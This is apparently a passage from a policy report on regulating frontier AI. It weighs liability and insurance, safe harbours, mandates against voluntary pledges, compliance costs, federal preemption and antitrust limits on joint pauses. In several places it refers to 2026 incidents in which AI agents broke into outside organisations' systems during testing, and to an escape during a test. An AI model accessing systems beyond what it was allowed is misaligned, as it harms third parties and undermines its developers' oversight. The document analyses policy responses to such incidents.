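A $300 million safeguard that removed this risk would be well worth its cost to the public, but it would cost the developer's shareholders three times as much as the liability it saved them. Shareholders can't lose more than their investment, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above $100 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Managers may still buy the safeguard out of concern for their reputation or for other people, but the law gives them only a tenth of the financial incentive they should have.

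The problem doesn't arise with small harms. The same developer could easily pay for the pharmacy's losses, so liability can work well for break-ins of that size if courts let victims recover damages.

### How insurers treat AI risk

Insurance might cover some of the damages that a developer couldn't pay itself. An insurer also has its own reasons to inspect a developer and charge more for bad practices, as the nuclear industry's insurer does. But it needs to know roughly how likely a loss is, and frontier AI has little history on which to base an estimate.

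In 2025 many insurers became more cautious about AI. In November the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policies for much of the US industry, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Other insurers saw a new market, and that same year insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering companies against losses from faulty AI tools through a start-up called Armilla.

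Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at the same time. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so one fault could affect many of them, whereas fires in different towns are mostly independent.

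Frontier developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. A newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. A year later, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance might not be enough for a catastrophic incident and that no single insurer might be able to provide enough (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies preparing to sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe.

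Copyright claims are a familiar legal risk, but Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that the company has promised some parties unlimited compensation for certain losses.

### Proposals to strengthen liability

Legislators could make insurance compulsory, as most places do for drivers. If developers had to carry $10 billion of cover on top of their own assets, at a price that reflected their risk, the developer worth $100 billion would face an expected cost of 0.001 × $110 billion = $110 million, 10% more than before. For a start-up worth $1 billion that created the same risk, the expected cost would rise from $1 million to $11 million. Compulsory insurance would therefore do most to stop small companies from taking risks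 they could not pay for.

AI developers could raise more by pooling their liability, as US nuclear operators do. Under a 1957 law, the owner of a reactor must buy private insurance, and since 1975 all reactor owners have had to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that insurance covers. This makes about $16 billion available, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. If six frontier developers each pledged $10 billion, they would create a $60 billion fund and have a strong reason to check each other's safety, though the fund would cover only 6% of a $1 trillion disaster.

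Another idea is to penalise a developer for a near miss, or a small incident, according to how much worse it could have been. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) develops it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In the earlier example, liability leaves out $900 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. If the same carelessness also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller incident that a victim can prove, a penalty of $9 billion for that incident would make up the difference:

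0.1 × $9 billion = $900 million

The developer could afford this penalty and would pay it before a catastrophe happened. However, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred, and if its estimate were ten times too high, the penalty would be too. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times a claimant's actual loss. The pharmacy lost $5 million, and nine times that is $45 million, only 1/200 of the penalty needed. A legislature would probably have to create a separate civil penalty and reduce it for developers that report incidents promptly, because developers would otherwise have a strong reason to hide incidents.

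The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This closely fits the pharmacy's case, since nobody told the agent to attack it. If the final text imposes liability without requiring proof of carelessness, the pharmacy would not have to prove the hardest parts of a negligence claim. The text would also need to cover purely financial losses, or the pharmacy might recover little even if it won. The clause seems less suited to cases where a criminal deliberately uses a model to attack someone, and it would not increase a developer's ability to pay damages after a catastrophe.

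Other American proposals have similar aims. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers. The Senate draft that Stan describes would create a duty of care for AI companies, but it would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could remove California's ban on blaming the AI.

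In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims get evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the breaches have led to renewed calls for such a law. The EU's new rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, make companies strictly liable for faulty software. However, they compensate only individuals, so a business like the pharmacy could not use them.

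### The exchange in a safe harbour

A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets a stated standard. Ohio has offered one for cybersecurity since 2018. A company that follows a recognised security programme, such as the one published by NIST, can use this as a defence if hackers steal its data and customers sue.

As first introduced, SB 813, California's 2025 certification bill, would have given certified AI developers protection from lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Developers could have chosen whether to seek a certificate, and the attorney general would have approved the certifiers.

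The exchange could benefit both sides. A developer would know in advance what it had to do, instead of waiting years for a jury to decide what was reasonable. The public would get outside checks before any harm occurred, including at companies that would never volunteer for them. Private bodies could hire specialists and update their tests every few months, which legislators can't do. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a broader case for this approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They proposed that governments set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways of meeting them.

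Certifiers might compete on leniency instead. A developer wants a certificate that is cheap and easy to get, and can take its business elsewhere if a certifier is strict. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) found this problem among private garages that test car emissions in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars, and a garage that failed a car was more likely to lose the customer.

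A ban on paying for a particular result would not remove an evaluator's incentive to favour the developer that pays it. Anthropic's draft federal bill includes such a ban but lets developers pay their own evaluators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator could obey the ban and still judge a developer leniently to get its contract renewed.

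Under SB 813, the attorney general could withdraw approval from a bad certifier. That would help if the attorney general's office had staff who could recognise a weak test. Ohio's safe harbour relies on security standards that experts had refined for years, whereas frontier AI has no agreed standard that a certifier could apply or an official could check.

A carelessly issued certificate could leave victims worse off than no certificate, because they might lose cases they would otherwise have won. Legislators could limit this danger by treating a certificate as evidence of reasonable care that a victim can rebut, and by cancelling it if the developer withheld information. They could also exclude break-ins by the developer's own agents from this protection, since outside victims never agreed to take part in the test. If victims could also sue careless certifiers, certifiers would have a reason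 to be strict, though they would need insurance to pay large claims.

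## Voluntary or mandatory: the arguments tested

A safe harbour leaves the choice with the developer, which can do without a certificate and take its chances in court. A mandate is a legal duty that applies whether the developer likes it or not, backed by an authority that can investigate and penalise. People who want mandates for frontier AI have to defend four claims:

1. Some of the harm falls on people outside the company.
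2. Competition penalises a company that is careful when its rivals are not.
3. Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps its promises.
4. A government can write and enforce something better.

They need all four, because even if promises work badly, a law could work worse.

### Harm to outsiders

The organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 had not agreed to take part in any tests. A developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on protecting those organisations.

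But developers also suffer when things go wrong. After the breaches, OpenAI faced lawsuits, official inquiries and bad publicity, and Basu reports that Sam Altman put off the company's share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Such consequences give a company its own reasons to be careful. However, it faces them only if people find out about the harm and trace it to the company, and it can't lose more than it is worth. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, seems to have failed to reduce pollution because other people suffered much of the harm.

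A rule that slows developers can also hurt outsiders, who share in AI's benefits, such as new medicines. This is a serious objection to holding back a whole model, but it hardly applies to easy precautions such as disconnecting a test computer from the internet.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each developing a new model. Each can be careful, by spending extra months on testing and monitoring, or fast, by skipping that work. The table shows what each company earns, in invented points, with company A's figure first.

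| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A is fast | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B is careful, A gets 10 by being fast and 8 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 5 by being fast and 3 by being careful. Being fast is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 5 although both would have had 8 if they had been careful.

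Now suppose the law penalises being fast, and P is the penalty a fast company can expect on average. Being careful becomes the best choice if:

10 − P < 8 and 5 − P < 3

Both are true when P is more than 2. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed 8, because 0.25 × 8 = 2. If it catches half of them, a fine just above 4 is enough, so better inspection can make up for smaller fines.

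If each point is worth $100 million, the fine would have to exceed $800 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would not change the decision of a company that cared only about money, even if it was certain to be caught. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, so a developer can't easily predict the penalty. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be large enough for the biggest developers.

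Large fines can also encourage companies to look for loopholes. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that the cost of complying with the EU AI Act gives companies a reason to avoid as much of it as they can, while its heavy penalties give them a reason to obey its wording. A developer that found a loophole could work as fast as before without risking a fine.

The game also leaves out the fact that real developers compete again and again. Suppose each company stays careful as long as the other does, but is fast for ever once the other has cheated. Cheating gains a company 2 points once, and then costs it 3 points in every later round, when it gets 5 where it would have had 8. If the company values each round at a fraction d of the one before, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

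3d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 2, which means d ≥ 0.4

Two reasonably patient companies could therefore keep their promises without any law.

This works only if each company can see what the other is doing and both expect many more rounds. A developer that thinks its next model could give it a permanent lead will care little about later rounds. There are also more than two frontier developers, and one fast company can spoil the arrangement for all of them. Some developers cited this worry when they weakened their promises to pause.

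Customers could change the payoffs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House in September that "safety is how trust is earned". If a fast company lost so many customers that it earned only 7 points against a careful rival, two careful companies would have no reason to speed up. Customer pressure may work for failures that customers notice, such as a coding agent deleting their files. It is less likely to work for failures they never hear about, such as an escape during a test.

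### Verification and the quality of government decisions

A developer can address doubts about its promises by letting outsiders investigate. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face breach, although it limited what the investigators could examine. But the companies that most need checking are the least likely to invite investigators. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many others in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. The signatories objected that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Mission Local describes a case that supports this objection. Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which AI agents hijacked a German website, and the company had not disclosed it.

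It is harder to show that a government would do better. In 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the decision came out of a struggle for influence among advisers, cabinet members, business leaders and others close to President Trump. CAISI, the government's testing centre, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision.

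Opponents of mandates can reasonably ask why anyone would give such a government more power. One answer is that it used this power without a law on frontier AI. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal, which would make a decision like this harder to win through lobbying. Hashim and colleagues say that Senator Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

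Officials also need little judgment to enforce many useful rules. A regulator can require complete test records, or fine a company for a false statement, without understanding a model better than its developer does. Deciding whether a model is aligned would take much more skill, and nobody can yet measure alignment reliably. The case for mandates is therefore strong for simple duties and much weaker for a pass-or-fail test of alignment.

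### Rules that go out of date

Opponents of mandatory rules argue that a law would lock in today's methods. For years many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months, partly because of US government guidance. In 2017 NIST, the government's standards agency, advised against this because people responded by choosing weak, predictable passwords. Many organisations kept the old rule anyway. A statute that required a particular test for AI models could likewise stay in force after the test stopped being useful.

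*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that regulating the future is difficult, but that rules have to be specific to mean anything. Vague rules therefore don't solve the problem, and it is better to put the specific parts where someone can change them quickly. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice said they wanted regular updates and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that would apply immediately.

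Of the two main American state laws, New York's lets the regulator write rules itself, as FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains, while California's only lets officials recommend new definitions to the legislature. California's law is therefore more likely to become outdated. But New York's gives unelected officials more power, so companies have more reason to worry about how those officials will use it.

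Companies can change their frameworks much faster than governments can change any of these laws, but some of the changes so far have weakened the frameworks.

### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs vary widely, mainly because they cover different rules. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest duties then under discussion for general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The organisation was arguing for stricter rules at the time, but describes its assumptions as very conservative.

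In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided this among the 15 companies the rule might cover and got 333 hours each. Trade groups called the official figure far too low, and one technology executive thought a company might pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots, whose estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. He calls all such estimates "heroic". In 2018 Congress's auditors reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million.

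Even the high figures are small next to the cost of a frontier model. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, a training run at California's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. For a run that costs $80 million:

333 hours × $150 an hour ≈ $50,000, or about 0.06%

$815,500 ÷ $80 million ≈ 1%

Opponents of regulation often cite much larger numbers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) mentions estimates that the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, or €400,000 for some types. Germany's statistical office estimated that compliance would cost roughly $600,000 initially and another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. But the German figure is for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A $600,000 bill would be a heavy burden for a start-up that spends $2 million on such a product, but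 that start-up would not be a frontier developer.

Paperwork also costs little compared with the computing power that OpenAI uses for monitoring. The company said that its stricter controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A law that required every developer to adopt the same controls would cost far more than any of these estimates for paperwork.

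Whether this favours large companies depends on the type of cost. The cost of monitoring grows with the amount of training, so a company that trains half as much pays roughly half as much. Lawyers, policies and review committees cost about the same whatever the company's size. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could become a "moat" that protects established developers from newer ones.

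Thresholds protect the smallest companies from most of this, so the companies most at risk are those just above a threshold. A developer with $600 million in revenue might need the same committees as one with $50 billion. Legislators could reduce the problem by phasing in duties as a company grows, as the original FRONTIER Act did. Automation might also help. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that companies will eventually have to check their compliance mostly with software.

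### Conflicting state laws and the federal override

A developer that operates across the United States has to follow several state laws. California's and New York's differ in places, but a company can comply with both. For example, it can meet both states' deadlines for reporting incidents by keeping to New York's shorter one. State laws would conflict if one required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

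Still, each additional state that regulates AI adds work, and the Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws. Only Congress can do this directly; a president can tell government lawyers to challenge a state law in court, as Trump did in December 2025, but can't repeal it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at an override since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

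In March the White House (2026) recommended that Congress let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those on fraud, against AI companies, but said states should not "be permitted to regulate AI development". If Congress agreed, SB 53 would probably not survive. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might, because it relies on general laws. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write rules for AI. Together, these recommendations could have produced a national standard with very few requirements.

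In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan offered a compromise draft that paired a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, even though Trahan is one of them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

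House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The three main bills of December would all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The inconvenience of many state laws is a good reason to pass one national law, but it does little to justify having no law at all. ARI and its allies want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. Companies would still have to keep track of several legislatures, but states would have less reason to add their own requirements if the federal minimum were strong.

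### Companies moving abroad

Strict rules might drive AI development to other countries. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), warned Governor Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws held back their competitors. He asked the governor to imagine the space race if California had burdened its aerospace industry with regulation.

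A company can't escape most rules on sales by moving its offices. The EU AI Act, for example, covers any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. But a company can decide not to sell there. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable, though it did not move any of its work.

Rules on training and internal testing are easier to avoid, since a company could train its models in a country without them. But it would need enough chips, electricity and skilled staff there, and few places have all three. No frontier developer left California when SB 53 took effect, but complying with it costs little. A law that could stop a training run for months would give companies a much stronger reason to leave.

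Neither American law nor American companies' voluntary promises can control a Chinese company that trains its models in China. The risk from foreign competitors is a reason to keep compliance costs low and to negotiate with other governments. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was increasingly convinced that compatible international standards would be necessary.

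### Whether regulators have enough staff

The EU's AI Office is larger than its critics sometimes suggest, with more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Politis, in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, counts 71 people in the two units most concerned with enforcement, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

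The Code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Seventy-one officials would then amount to about 5 to 14 per company, although many of them have other duties. The nonprofit Pour Demain nevertheless considers the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

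Finding the right people is a separate problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* contrasts the office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which avoided much of the usual government bureaucracy and started with £100 million. The EU office had €46.5 million, and at least two of its staff left for the British institute.

The United States is in a much weaker position. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small. In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and asked it to allow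 publication where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

Funding would be the easiest part to fix. Obernolte has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. An equal share for each of the six companies in the White House Accord would be about $17 million, or 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion.

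But legislators often pass laws without funding enforcement, so this objection deserves more weight than the arithmetic suggests. It applies most to duties that need expert officials, such as approving models before release. A duty to tell victims about a break-in needs hardly any staff, because victims who aren't told can complain when they find out.

### Companies that ask for regulation

OpenAI's position has changed greatly. Its leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 the company lobbied against SB 53, arguing that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". In September 2026 Lehane called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Until Congress acts, he wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later copy, which he calls "reverse federalism".

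Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That is hard to reconcile with the company's lobbying unless he meant support after the law passed. He was more open about some other California bills, saying the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

Many people suspect that OpenAI wants rules that would hold back its competitors. It has already built an expensive monitoring system, so a law requiring everyone to build one would cost its rivals more than OpenAI. In a well-known precedent, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from Philip Morris. Major public health groups also supported the bill.

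Lehane replies that the rules should apply only to the handful of well-funded companies at the frontier, and should not entrench them. This limit would exempt start-ups, but it would still cover a company close to catching up with OpenAI.

The game between A and B suggests a less cynical explanation. Each company earns 5 points when both are fast and would earn 8 if a law made both careful. So a company could sincerely ask for a rule that binds both it and its rivals, while refusing to take the same precaution alone.

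Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, so they can learn more from the text of its proposals. In September OpenAI said that if a model gets past a developer's security during development and materially accesses, alters or destroys another organisation's systems or confidential information, the developer should have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. This goes further than OpenAI's August proposal, which focused on monitoring and confidential information. Under the September rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face, so the rule would bind the company that proposed it.

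Companies may also ask for a weak law to prevent a strong one. Hashim criticizes Anthropic's leaked draft bill on these grounds, and he considers it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. He fears that Congress would pass the draft and then feel it had dealt with the problem.

### Agreeing to slow down

Any developer can pause its own training, but an agreement among several developers to pause together is legally much riskier, even though it would raise A's and B's scores from 5 points each to 8.

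American competition law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output are especially suspect. The EU has a similar ban. Developers that agreed to delay their next models could look like a cartel, since they would save money and face less competition while customers waited for better products. Competition authorities would not be persuaded by the points in the game, because those count only what the companies earn.

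A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that a court could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself was dangerous.

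Agreements about technology can also break the law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be agreeing to be more careful rather than less, but they would still replace competition over technology with a private deal.

Competition law usually allows developers to cooperate in more modest ways, such as sharing information about security flaws or developing common tests, because courts weigh the benefits of such agreements against the harm to competition. Developers can ask the US Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop customers or rivals from suing, and a successful claimant can recover three times its losses. Developers can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down.

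Lehane wants developers to work on shared standards now, "with or without government support", and he wants standards to cover when development should slow or stop. A promise by all developers to stop at the same point would be much riskier legally than a standard for measuring danger, which would be fairly safe.

Congress could exempt such agreements from competition law. In its March recommendations, the White House suggested an exemption to let writers and artists bargain collectively with AI companies, but it suggested none for safety. A sensible exemption would require the companies to publish the agreement and a regulator to approve it, ban any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a year or two. Otherwise the largest developers could use it to keep smaller ones from catching up.

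A mandate avoids the problem because the companies could all slow down at once without making a deal with each other. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require developers to set limits on how fast their models improve and to keep to them.

### Mixed designs

Governments can combine voluntary and compulsory rules. The EU sets binding duties in the AI Act and offers a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the legal benefit of following the Code a strong incentive to sign, although that benefit is weaker than the presumption of compliance that comes with following an official standard.

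In 2025 OpenAI proposed a looser arrangement to California, in which the state would treat a developer as complying with its law if the developer had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. This would save duplicate work, and OpenAI's Lehane had a point when he wrote that a state can't do tests that need classified information. But a developer could sign an agreement and then break it, and an agreement with CAISI could require very little. SB 53 as passed includes a narrower version that lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

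A law can also give companies time to keep a promise and then apply only to those that break it. Europe did this slowly with phone chargers. In 2009 Apple, Nokia, Samsung and other manufacturers promised the European Commission they would adopt a common charger. The number of charger types fell from about 30 to three, but Apple kept its own connector. The EU passed a law in 2022, and it took effect for phones at the end of 2024, 15 years after the promise.

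Legislators could avoid such a delay by passing the law at the start and making it depend on a date. For the accord's promise of outside audits, the clause might be:

> A developer that has not published the conclusions of an independent audit by 1 July 2027 must undergo an annual audit by an auditor the regulator appoints.

Anyone could see whether the company had published its audit, so nobody would have to decide whether self-regulation had "failed". A careful company would keep the freedom to choose its auditor even if a rival broke its word. But a company could satisfy the clause with a superficial audit, so the law would also have to state what the auditor must examine.

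A deadline of this kind can also speed up a slow regulator. In 1984 the US Congress, tired of waiting for the Environmental Protection Agency to write rules on hazardous waste, set dates after which companies could no longer put untreated waste in landfills unless the agency had written treatment standards by then. This gave companies that wanted to keep using landfills a reason to help the agency finish. An AI law could do the same with a default rule, such as a ban on internet connections during hacking tests, that would apply until the regulator had written a better one.
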